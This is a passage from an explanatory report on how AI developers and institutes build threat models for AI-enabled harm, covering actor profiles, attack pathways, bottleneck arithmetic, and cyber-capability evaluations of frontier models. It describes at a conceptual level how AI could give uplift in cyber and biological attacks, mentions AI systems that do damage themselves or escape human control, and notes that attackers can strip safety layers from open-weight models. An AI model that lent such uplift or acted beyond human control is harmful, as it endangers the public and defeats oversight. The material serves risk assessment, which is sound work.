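# Threat models for AI-enabled harm: what they contain and how they are structured

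## What a threat model is and why AI assessment uses one

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what result. A threat model for artificial intelligence (AI) also describes which steps an AI system makes easier, for whom, and how that compares with what those people could already do. AI developers and government institutes write threat models mainly for severe harms, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on a power grid. Most involve a human attacker, but in some the AI system itself does the damage. Developers and institutes use them to decide which of a model's abilities to test and how worried to be about the results.

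Test results alone do not show how much harm an AI model would cause in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run. They had no human help, and the institute had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed at every attempt. This is strong evidence of the two models' ability. But the institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with either one. It also does not show how many people would attempt such an attack, which organisations they would target, or how much a break-in would harm the victims.

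The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) explains why a model's capabilities alone do not determine how dangerous it is. Harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. The others may require physical infrastructure or a means of distribution. Attackers may already have tools that serve them better than the model would, and controls on dangerous materials may affect the real risk more than the model's capabilities do. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize company policies for setting thresholds on model capabilities, which are only the source of the risk.

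### What goes into one

The clearest official definition comes from the same U.S. AI Safety Institute guidelines, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released as a second public draft of voluntary best practices. The institute's name for a single threat model of misuse is a "threat profile". It recommends that developers draw up a list of these before they train a model, working from what similar models already in use can do. For each profile the developer identifies:

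1. the actor or actors who may misuse the model;
2. the chain of tasks that leads to the harm;
3. the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task;
4. the harm or harms that the model could help those actors bring about.

The third item, the list of tasks, is the most useful. In a ransomware attack, criminals break into a company's network, spread through it, encrypt the files, demand payment and launder the money. A language model might find the flaw that lets them in and write the encryption code, but be no help with laundering the money. An analyst who has to go through the tasks one at a time is less likely to conclude that a model enables ransomware just because it can write malware.

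The glossary of the same draft gives a slightly different list: the malicious task, the actor, how the actor could use the model, and the mechanism of harm. That version is weaker, because a developer could satisfy it with a sentence about a single task without setting out the chain. The institute also notes that one capability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal organisation and a nation state would use automated discovery of software flaws for different purposes.

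Four items are enough to describe a threat, but judging it requires more fields. For risk assessment, the institute itself tells developers to consider motivation, willingness and capacity to do harm, the number of malicious actors who may exist, and the tools they already have. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) found that assumptions about the actor routinely go unstated or vary between assessments. It proposes describing every actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These don't include motive, so intent needs a separate field. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, adds bottlenecks. It wants its members to find the steps that present attackers with the biggest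 obstacles. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds how the developer releases the model.

The table sets out the full list, with an invented ransomware group as the example.

| Field | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who would cause the harm | A small criminal group |
| Intent | What they want and whom they would hurt to get it | Money, from any firm likely to pay |
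| Resources | Skill, people, equipment, money and time | Four people, ordinary coding skill, six months |
| Pathway | The ordered steps from first attempt to harm | Break in, spread, encrypt, demand, launder |
| Bottleneck | A step that stops most attempts or takes a large share of the resources | Breaking into a well-kept network |
| Baseline | What the actor could do without the model under assessment | Buy stolen passwords and try them |
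| Uplift | The improvement over the baseline that the model gives | Finding an unpatched flaw in a day |
| Size of harm | The loss from each success | The ransom and three weeks of lost business |
| Release condition | How the developer makes the model available | To the public, through an interface with safeguards |

A scenario is one concrete combination of actor, target, method and outcome, like the one in the right-hand column. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond the baseline, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines cover only this risk.

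When no human attacker is involved, two of the fields need replacing, because an AI system has no criminal motive or money in the ordinary sense. Analysts instead describe its propensities (what it tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do) and its affordances (the tools, permissions and access that let it act). The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists both among the sources of risk, along with capabilities.

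### Two origins, and a muddle over names

The word "threat" comes from computer security, where defenders have long listed the steps an intruder has to take, in order, and looked for places to stop him. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat modelling for AI as an adaptation of this practice and of similar work in national security. It also recommends templates from computer security: the Cyber Kill Chain for the stages of an attack, MITRE ATT&CK for attackers' tactics and techniques, and STRIDE for sorting threats into types. Zhang sees a limit to this adaptation, because analysts built the Kill Chain and ATT&CK from attacks they had already observed, whereas a developer deciding whether to release a model has to describe people who have not yet had access to it.

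The other origin is safety engineering, particularly for nuclear reactors, where accidents can happen without anyone intending them. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes hazard from risk. A hazard is a source of danger, such as the ocean. Crossing it in a rowboat is very risky, but the liner Queen Elizabeth is a safeguard that makes the risk small. An AI model that can find unknown flaws in software is a hazard in this sense. It becomes part of a threat when somebody is able and willing to use it against others. Describing the risk also requires stating how likely the harm is and how large it would be.

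Kaplan and Garrick reduced the analysis of risk to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a line in a table, made up of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its consequence $x_i$, and the risk is the whole table:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

In a footnote, they define hazard as the same table without the probabilities, a set of pairs $(s_i, x_i)$. A threat model is close to this set of pairs, with the actor and the steps written into each scenario. Adding estimates of likelihood and of the size of the harm turns it into a risk model.

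Kaplan and Garrick also objected to the common saying that risk is probability times consequence. Suppose one danger has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 10,000 people, and another is certain to kill ten people every year. Both work out to ten deaths a year, yet few people would call the two risks the same. They preferred to say "probability and consequence", and to draw a curve showing how probable it is that the damage will reach any given level.

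Writers on AI still differ over how to express risk. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm for each pathway by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success. They want outsiders to be able to compare and audit companies, and a single number suits that purpose. Murray and colleagues start from much the same factors but carry the uncertainty in each one through the calculation, so that they can state the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum. Since many AI threat models concern rare catastrophes, that form of answer keeps more of the information that matters. Aven (2010) lists both expected loss and the triplet among several definitions of risk in use.

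Threat models also share a problem with reactor safety analysis. The list of possible scenarios is endless and any analysis has to stop somewhere, so a critic can always say that the dangerous scenario is the missing one. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that the list could never be complete, but denied that this was a reason against building reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They proposed adding a line to the table for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. They noted that one piece of evidence always bears on that probability, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet. This is weak evidence for a new AI model, since most of the years without such an event came before the model existed. The U.S. AI Safety Institute adds that general-purpose models are used in fields their developers never considered, which makes the "other" category larger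 than it would be for a reactor.

The two traditions have left AI assessment with two names for nearly the same activity. The Frontier Model Forum uses "threat modelling", while the Code of Practice uses "risk modelling" in its safety and security chapter, which the European Commission says matters only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. The Code defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk from a model might materialise. It acknowledges that people often use the two terms interchangeably, but avoids "threat modelling" because that term already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

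The worry is fair, because a security engineer who hears "threat model" usually thinks of a system to defend and the ways into it. In most AI misuse, the model is the attacker's tool and the target is somewhere else, and in cases where humans lose control of an AI system there may be no attacker. The Code's wording also has a drawback, because its "risk modelling" leaves out estimates of probability and severity, which fall under a separate measure on "risk estimation". Murray and colleagues use "risk modeling" to cover both scenarios and numbers, so a reader who moves between these documents has to check each time whether the phrase includes numbers.

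### From threat model to test to threshold

Assessors use a threat model to decide what to measure. Every step in the ransomware group's pathway has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances of each step, given success in the ones before it. Anterola and colleagues use this method. Suppose for simplicity that the pathway has three steps. The group succeeds at two of them 90 percent of the time and at the third, breaking in, 5 percent of the time, so about 4 percent of its attempts succeed overall. An AI model that makes one of the easy steps certain raises that to 4.5 percent. An AI model that raises the success rate for breaking in to 50 percent raises overall success to about 40 percent. Breaking in is the bottleneck, so the capability to test is finding and exploiting flaws in real systems.

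Assessors then match a test to that capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion to Murray and colleagues' paper, does this factor by factor. For steps that depend on exploiting flaws in production systems, it generally uses BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay outsiders to report them. For steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, it uses another benchmark, Cybench. Similarly, the Zero Energy result provides a good deal of evidence about the break-in step in a threat model for attacks on company networks, but almost none about a threat model whose bottleneck is growing a pathogen.

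Murray and colleagues give another reason to consider the whole pathway. A capability that looks harmless when tested alone may become harmful when combined with a second capability, or once the system has access to the right tool.

The last link is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer commits to further assessment or to safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, applies when a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's uplift is enough for "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model can meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Estimating how much harm an ability could cause requires the number of attackers, their baseline and the release condition, which are fields of the threat model rather than test results.

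How a model is released can change the estimated harm a good deal. Anterola and colleagues set the harm from a model available to the public through an interface at 1 and scale other release conditions against it. Access limited to vetted users falls below 1. Open weights, which anyone can download, can go above 1 because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers. Anterola and colleagues chose the scaling factors as illustrative guesses, and they say the evidence is weakest for this part of their model.

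Developers do not always show these links. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 14 percent for risk modelling. The company had promised to rate each harm by likelihood, severity and observability, but the raters could not tell how it would reach the scores. They asked the company to break each harm down into a step-by-step causal pathway, with distinct threat scenarios, and to publish the result.

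## Actor, intent, resources and target

Each entry should specify whether the actor is one person, a criminal group or a state agency, and whether the aim is mass harm, money, espionage or disruption. Assessors need these details to design a test or interpret its result, and labels such as "terrorists" or "hackers" are too vague to be much use. The entry should also cover the actor's skill, people, money, time and access to the AI model, along with the materials the attack requires. Finally, it should estimate how many such actors exist, because a method available to five groups calls for different precautions from one available to fifty thousand people.

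For chemical and biological weapons, the U.S. AI Safety Institute separates states, which often have several expert scientists and specialised facilities, from non-state actors. It gives three examples of non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding and perhaps access to a laboratory, an individual with a PhD or equivalent experience, and a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise. It suggests rating each on scientific expertise, time, ability to get materials, and ability to obtain and use AI models, which includes retraining a model, bypassing its safeguards and stealing its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Zhang likewise rates skill with AI separately from knowledge of the weapon. A programmer who can remove a model's refusals may be unable to judge its advice on growing bacteria.

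In computer security, defenders usually sort attackers by motive and sophistication, and the institute recommends that AI developers do the same. Criminals after money may want a ransom or trade secrets. Hackers working for a state may want to spy or sabotage. Other groups sell newly found software flaws, or access to networks they have already entered, to buyers who carry out the attacks.

The actor's aim largely determines the target, and the target determines how much skill the actor needs. A ransomware gang can try a thousand firms and break into one that hasn't updated its software, while an intelligence service that wants one ministry's files has to get past that ministry's defences. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several developers' cyber thresholds require the AI to be useful against well-defended systems, but that there is little agreement among developers on what counts as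 well defended. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that automation could make it worthwhile to attack victims who now yield too little to justify an expert's time. An assessor who took the list of targets from past attacks would miss these victims.

### Scales for ability

Several of these documents use a scale of "operational capacity" that RAND, a US research organisation, devised for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level sets an upper limit on the people, time and money used in a single operation.

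| Level | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A hundred, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
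| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | A thousand, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion |

To work out how well a developer must protect its weights from thieves, RAND listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and asked experts how feasible each would be at each operational capacity (OC) level. The figures define the levels, and the titles are only examples. Since the levels describe operations, the same state can operate at OC4 or OC5, depending on how badly it wants the weights.

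A single scale makes comparison easy, but it assumes that an actor with more of one resource has more of them all. Zhang's counterexample is a small cell of home-grown extremists that might have little money or equipment but plenty of expertise and patience. OC3 is particularly mixed, since it includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, and RAND scored each method according to whichever of them would be best at it. The budgets can also mislead, because a state that has already built its tools pays far less for its next attack than an outsider starting from nothing. RAND's experts also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two highest levels, where most operations stay secret.

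*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to the theft of the techniques behind AI models. Participants in the study thought that human routes, such as an employee talking too freely, were highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5, so the attacker's level makes little difference for a target of that kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses the same levels for people who misuse a model, with OC3 for a ransomware scenario and OC4 for one about disrupting infrastructure. The scale suits both scenarios because they are cyber operations. A biological threat model would need more, because the scale does not cover laboratory experience or access to pathogens.

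The AI Office's Code of Practice also describes an adversary in numbers. It defines "non-state external threats" as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million, with major attack infrastructure already in place but no existing access to the target organisation. This is close to RAND's OC3 without the insiders, whom the Code treats separately. Under the Code's security requirements, developers must state which attackers their defences are meant to keep away from the model, and must include non-state external threats.

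Those figures do not describe the people who might misuse a model. For misuse, the Code lists the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk but gives no figures. It requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the relevant misusers would be, which leaves each developer to decide who those misusers are. They may have little in common with thieves. Google DeepMind's framework, as Zhang quotes it, states that the actors likely to gain most help with chemical or biological weapons are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the OC3 level.

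For misuse, developers more often describe the actor by education. Zhang collected the descriptions in twelve companies' safety policies as of April 2026. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's policy refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree, and Microsoft's distinguishes medium-skilled actors from experts with a PhD. Amazon's cyber threshold assumes an actor with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor in either field.

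A degree is easy to check when recruiting volunteers for a trial, but it's a poor measure of practical laboratory skill. Zhang draws on a 2014 study by Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, who classes people with a general education and no practical expertise as novices. A physics graduate and a biology graduate who has spent two years growing cells both have an "undergraduate science degree", but only the biology graduate knows what a contaminated culture looks like. A degree also doesn't show how much time or money someone has. The AI company Magic included both in its 2024 policy, which describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. A tester can use these details to decide, for example, whether to let the model attempt a task five times or a hundred.

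### Why intent is a separate field

Many people have the training to do great harm and no wish to, and some have the wish but not the training. The common worry about AI and terrorism is that it will enlarge the overlap, by giving ability to people who already have the intent. In a population of $N$ people, the number with both is

$$N_{\text{both}} = N \times P(\text{intent}) \times P(\text{ability} \mid \text{intent})$$

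where the last term is the share of those with the intent who also have the ability.

In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, one in 100,000 (1,000 people) wants to commit mass murder with a pathogen, and one in 10,000 is able to. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of adults with both is 0.1, so most likely there is nobody. If AI extends the ability to one adult in a hundred, the expected number rises to ten, even though the number who want to commit mass murder has not changed. Murray and colleagues describe how Righetti and Halstead used similar reasoning to estimate how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza.

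The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on how ability is distributed and what counts as ability. Intent and ability may well be related. People set on mass murder may be less likely than others to complete years of training, or they may join a group that recruits for skill. A population-wide average hides both possibilities. Ability also has several parts, and AI may supply only some of them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that the impact may be limited if actors overcome the technical barriers but not the operational ones, such as getting equipment and materials. If only one in fifty of the newly knowledgeable people in the example could get what they needed, the number would fall from ten to 0.2, which is twice the starting figure instead of a hundred times it.

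Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk so far. It doesn't show whether attacks have been limited mainly by a lack of ability or a lack of intent. Help from AI would matter far more if many people want to attack but can't than if many can but hardly anyone wants to. Disagreement about AI and bioterrorism is therefore partly disagreement about how many people want to commit it, which testing a model can't determine. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers assess what the model can do and government agencies supply profiles of likely attackers.

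Intent may change too. The institute lists "motivational barriers" alongside technical and operational ones. The idea of using such a weapon has to occur to someone, the work has to look feasible, and fear of being caught or respect for international norms may hold people back. An AI model could make a complicated process look manageable and reduce the need for accomplices. It would then raise both terms in the formula, and an analysis that treats intent as a constant would understate the risk. The institute proposes that trials comparing people with and without AI help should record changes in their confidence and motivation as well as their success. This is sensible, but a volunteer's confidence in a supervised trial is weak evidence of how confident a terrorist would be.

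Separating the fields also makes estimates easier to interpret. RAND's feasibility scores combine the attackers' ability to carry out a theft with their willingness to attempt it, given the cost and danger. A low score for an armed break-in could therefore mean that the attackers would fail or that they would never risk it. Better physical security reduces their ability, but their willingness could change suddenly in a political crisis.

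The overlap argument is weaker for cybercrime, where many people already have the motive and the skill. AI may still bring in newcomers, but it can also let existing criminals attack more often or choose richer victims. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate the number of actors separately from the number of attempts each makes per year. The number of actors is among the hardest quantities to estimate. When nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they disagreed much more about AI's effect on quantities, such as the number of actors, than about its effect on the probability of success.

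### One capability, several threat profiles

Actors' intent and resources vary regardless of what the model can do, so assessors have to judge the same capability anew for each actor. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's example of automated flaw discovery, this means judging it separately for the criminals and the state.

Suppose a criminal group wants a quick payment from any company that will pay. It needs a flaw in widely used software, and it can succeed even if most of its attacks fail. Undiscovered flaws are expensive to buy and out of reach for many attackers, so a model that finds them cheaply would give the group access it lacked. Now suppose a state wants to read one foreign ministry's email for years. A failed attempt could alert the ministry. The state may already employ people who find such flaws, so the model would mainly save them time.

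The two profiles require different tests of the same ability. The institute observes that in some attacks a model can try many inputs until one works, whereas an attack on a closely monitored system may require high accuracy on every attempt. A model that succeeds once in fifty tries could therefore be very useful to the criminals but nearly useless to the spies. Ransom losses can also be measured in dollars, unlike the loss of diplomatic mail.

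### The missing skilled attacker

The Frontier Model Forum reviewed the cyber thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks and found that they mostly concern AI lowering barriers for low-skilled attackers. The thresholds generally do not cover highly skilled, well-funded groups, even though these groups may be capable of the greatest harm. The Forum suggests that such groups might matter less because they may get less immediate value from AI tools and may pay more attention to international norms.

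Neither reason justifies leaving them out. A small improvement for a team that can already break into power companies could do more damage than a large improvement for a beginner. Zhang argues that technically sophisticated actors can exploit partial capabilities that others would fail to use, so a model that doesn't help a novice in a trial may still help an expert who can spot its mistakes. And norms restrain some states more than others.

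In the nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. These results rest on estimates by experts and by language models standing in for experts, and the paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Still, the results do not support a threshold based only on novices.

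Some company policies do consider experts. Microsoft's cyber policy mentions "a well-resourced and expert actor", and Anthropic's and Meta's policies on chemical and biological weapons both describe expert teams. The Forum also leaves open how to compare two cases that a threshold written for one novice at a time does not cover: many novices who might together overwhelm defenders, and a single actor whom AI enables to carry out one very large attack.

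Practical difficulty probably explains part of the omission. A developer can recruit undergraduates for a trial but can't easily assemble a state weapons laboratory, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that organisations may be unable to simulate an attacker's resources, time and specialist knowledge. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in February 2026 when, according to Zhang, even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

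## The steps that lead to harm and the bottlenecks among them

After describing the actor, an analyst lists the steps that actor has to take to cause the harm. Analysts can work backwards from the harm, forwards from a first event, or start from a template. The choice affects which steps they notice, and so which ones look like bottlenecks.

### Building the pathway

Safety engineers use a fault tree to work backwards from an unwanted outcome to its causes. They write the outcome at the top, such as a hospital losing access to its patient records, and ask what would have to happen first. Intruders might encrypt the files, and the backups might also fail. The outcome requires both, so the engineers join them with an AND gate. The intruders could get in by tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. Either is enough, so the engineers put those two causes under an OR gate. They keep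 going until each cause is simple enough to assess.

An event tree works in the opposite direction. It starts with one event, such as an employee opening a malicious attachment, and branches at each safeguard. The first branch might depend on whether antivirus software blocks the file and, if it doesn't, the next on whether anyone notices the intruder. The branches end in outcomes that range from no harm to a long shutdown, including some that the analyst may not have had in mind. A fault tree covers only the outcome at its top, but it is better for finding different causes of that outcome. Murray and colleagues use a process close to fault-tree analysis to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, since they have already chosen the harm they want to explain.

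Computer security also has templates. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divides an attack into seven stages, from researching the target to stealing or destroying its data. MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of what defenders have seen attackers do. It lists many techniques under each of 14 "tactics", which are aims such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another.

ATT&CK is more of a checklist than a pathway. Its tactics follow the rough order of an attack, but real attackers skip, repeat and reorder them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* therefore goes through all 14 tactics for each of its nine risk models and leaves out any whose failure would not ruin the attack. The paper uses ATT&CK rather than the Kill Chain because the longer list suits both a hobbyist's simple attack and a state's complicated one. It also considers attack trees,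 the security version of fault trees, but does not use them because a tree drawn for one network is of little use for another, there is hardly any data on particular network set-ups, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers.

### The arithmetic of a pathway

The ransomware group's chance of success was the product of the chances of its steps. For any attack with $n$ necessary steps, the product is

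$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times \cdots \times P(s_n \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{n-1})$$

The vertical bars mean "given", and ignoring them can produce the wrong answer. Suppose half the groups that attempt a two-step attack are skilled and complete each step 80 percent of the time, while the rest complete each step 20 percent of the time. Overall, 34 percent of attempts succeed, because half the groups pass the first step and 68 percent of those, most of them skilled, also pass the second. Multiplying the average success rates of the two steps, 50 percent each, would give only 25 percent. Anterola and colleagues allow for this effect in their biological model by estimating each step separately for each level of actor, but they don't allow for it in their cyber model.

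Some steps offer more than one route. If a group can get into a network by phishing, with probability $p_1$, or by exploiting a flaw, with probability $p_2$, and can try both, its chance of getting in is

$$1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

If the two routes succeed with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, so the chance of getting in is 0.44. This assumes that the routes fail independently. In practice, a company that trains its staff to spot phishing probably also updates its software, so the same companies would tend to resist both routes, and the true chance of getting in would be lower. It can't fall below 0.3, the better route's chance of success.

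The formula also assumes that the attacker has time to try both routes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* has a separate category, "CHOICE", for steps where the attacker can try only one. At such a step, a group succeeds 30 percent of the time if it always picks phishing and 25 percent of the time if it picks at random.

Repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success, as alternative routes do. If each phishing email has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, and the emails succeed or fail independently, a campaign of a thousand emails has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The analyst therefore has to decide whether an "attempt" means one email or the whole campaign, and use that meaning for every step.

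### Why the weakest step matters

The ransomware group gained far more from help with its hardest step than from help with an easy one, because a step's chance of success can't exceed 100 percent. A step that succeeds 10 percent of the time can become up to ten times as likely to succeed, while one that succeeds 80 percent of the time can become at most 1.25 times as likely.

Removing one bottleneck usually exposes another. A pathway whose three steps have success probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 succeeds 2.4 percent of the time. If an AI model makes the first step certain, that rises to 24 percent, and the second step becomes the main obstacle. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asks evaluators to name both the bottleneck that a model weakens and the human and physical constraints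 that remain.

A pathway can also be difficult without having a bottleneck. If each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all ten is about 11 percent. If each step's chance rises to 95 percent, the overall chance rises to about 60 percent. The overall chance has increased more than fivefold, although each step has improved by less than a fifth. An AI system that becomes slightly more reliable at everything could have this effect, and an assessor who tested only the hardest step would miss it.

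Anterola and colleagues point out that analysts will underestimate the chance of success if they assign a single low probability to a step that attackers can complete by several routes. Their example is acquiring a biological agent, which someone might do by synthesis or by taking a sample from a culture collection. A low probability for one of those routes does not make the step a bottleneck as long as the other is open.

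The bottleneck can also change with the attacker's goal. Anterola and colleagues had to borrow step probabilities from a ransomware model for a scenario in which intruders take over a whole network. AI helped most with getting in and running malicious code in the ransomware model, but the hard parts of a simulated takeover were moving between machines and getting data out. When they varied just those two steps, the overall chance of success ranged from about 5 to 12 percent.

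### Measuring bottlenecks by cost

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines a bottleneck by resources instead of probability, as any stage that takes at least 10 percent of the resources for the whole attack. Its main concern is that AI will greatly reduce the resources needed for these stages, such as finding an unknown software flaw, which can take an expert months.

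They compare their method to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. To choose typical attacks for the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with records of past breaches. The AI records cover more than 20 countries and include everyday tasks, such as looking up published flaws and writing more persuasive scam emails. They chose seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown flaws.

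To find the expensive stages, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the WannaCry ransomware. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much direct spending each stage would take if a Google security specialist of median skill repeated the attack without AI. The researchers then converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year. Each expert assessed two attacks. Seven attacks had two estimates, and the other six had one, which a second expert then reviewed.

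| Kill Chain stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious program | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run it | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | Directs the infected machines | 3 | 6% |
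| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | 5 | 18% |

More than half of the cost came before the attacker had sent anything to the victim. But costs varied widely between attacks. The last stage cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 excluding SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign that reached its victims through a software supplier. In the large data breaches, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the stages.

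These estimates are a reasonable guide to where skilled people's time goes, but not to where attacks fail, since all 13 attacks were famous and most are famous because they worked. Pricing the labour at a Google salary also makes skilled work look more expensive, relative to equipment, than it would be for a gang in a low-wage country.

### How the two definitions differ

Murray and colleagues put more weight on the likelihood of each step than on its cost, and they suggest that likelihood may work for more kinds of risk. An attack's total cost is the sum of the costs of its steps, while its chance of success is the product of their probabilities. If AI cut the cost of weaponization by 90 percent, the average attack in the table would cost about a third less, and reconnaissance's share of the total would rise from 19 to 28 percent. If AI raised a step's probability from 0.1 to 1, the attack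 would succeed ten times as often.

If an attacker can keep trying, a low probability of success raises the cost of a step. A step that works one time in ten takes ten attempts on average, so it costs ten times as much as a single attempt. Cost doesn't capture the full difficulty when a failure alerts the victim or uses up material that the attacker can't replace. Judging by cost alone would then make a cheap but unreliable step look like less of an obstacle than it is.

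The choice of measure can hide a bottleneck. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven of the 13 attacks that Rodriguez and colleagues studied, but some of the models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* set its chance of success at 100 percent because an attack can't begin without it. They do the same for "resource development", the ATT&CK tactic that includes making or buying malware. In these models, failing at either tactic reduces the number of attempts, and doing either well raises the chance of success in later steps. The total therefore still includes AI's effect on reconnaissance, but the list of probabilities doesn't show reconnaissance as a bottleneck.

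Likelihood is probably the better measure for estimating harm, because harm depends on how many attacks succeed. But figures for how often a given step works are scarce, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. A security expert can more easily estimate how many days it takes to write a piece of malware. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to look for the biggest obstacles fits both definitions, but developers must still choose how to rank them.

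### What the evaluation found, and what has changed

To see how much an AI model could reduce these costs, Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of the time, 50 hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks. The company Pattern Labs had kept the challenges private, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. With up to 30 commands per challenge, the model solved 11: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

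The model succeeded most often at avoiding detection (40 percent of the time) and least often at exploiting flaws (about 6 percent). Small errors in its commands ruined long sequences, and it often got stuck trying minor variations of a standard approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at that point mainly made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale. They also argued that other evaluations focused too much on exploiting flaws and too little on reconnaissance, evasion and keeping a foothold.

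Their figures on resource use support giving attention to reconnaissance. The figures give less support for evasion, because they place evasion mainly in installation and in command and control, which together took less than a tenth of the resources. Evasion may still deserve the attention, since being caught can end an attack even at a stage that takes few resources.

These scores are now out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a benchmark based on the same framework, on which Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in November 2025 but completed none of the 13 newer challenges from start to finish. Models continued to struggle with long sequences for a few more months. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Anterola and colleagues report, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in February 2026 but never reached the end.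 In April, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. The Zero Energy results followed in December.

The method has remained useful longer than the scores. Google DeepMind still asks experts what each phase of a major attack would cost. It also estimates how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate, and uses the results to interpret its tests. However, the original cost shares describe attacks without AI, so they are a starting point rather than a current list of bottlenecks.

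### When to split a step and when to stop

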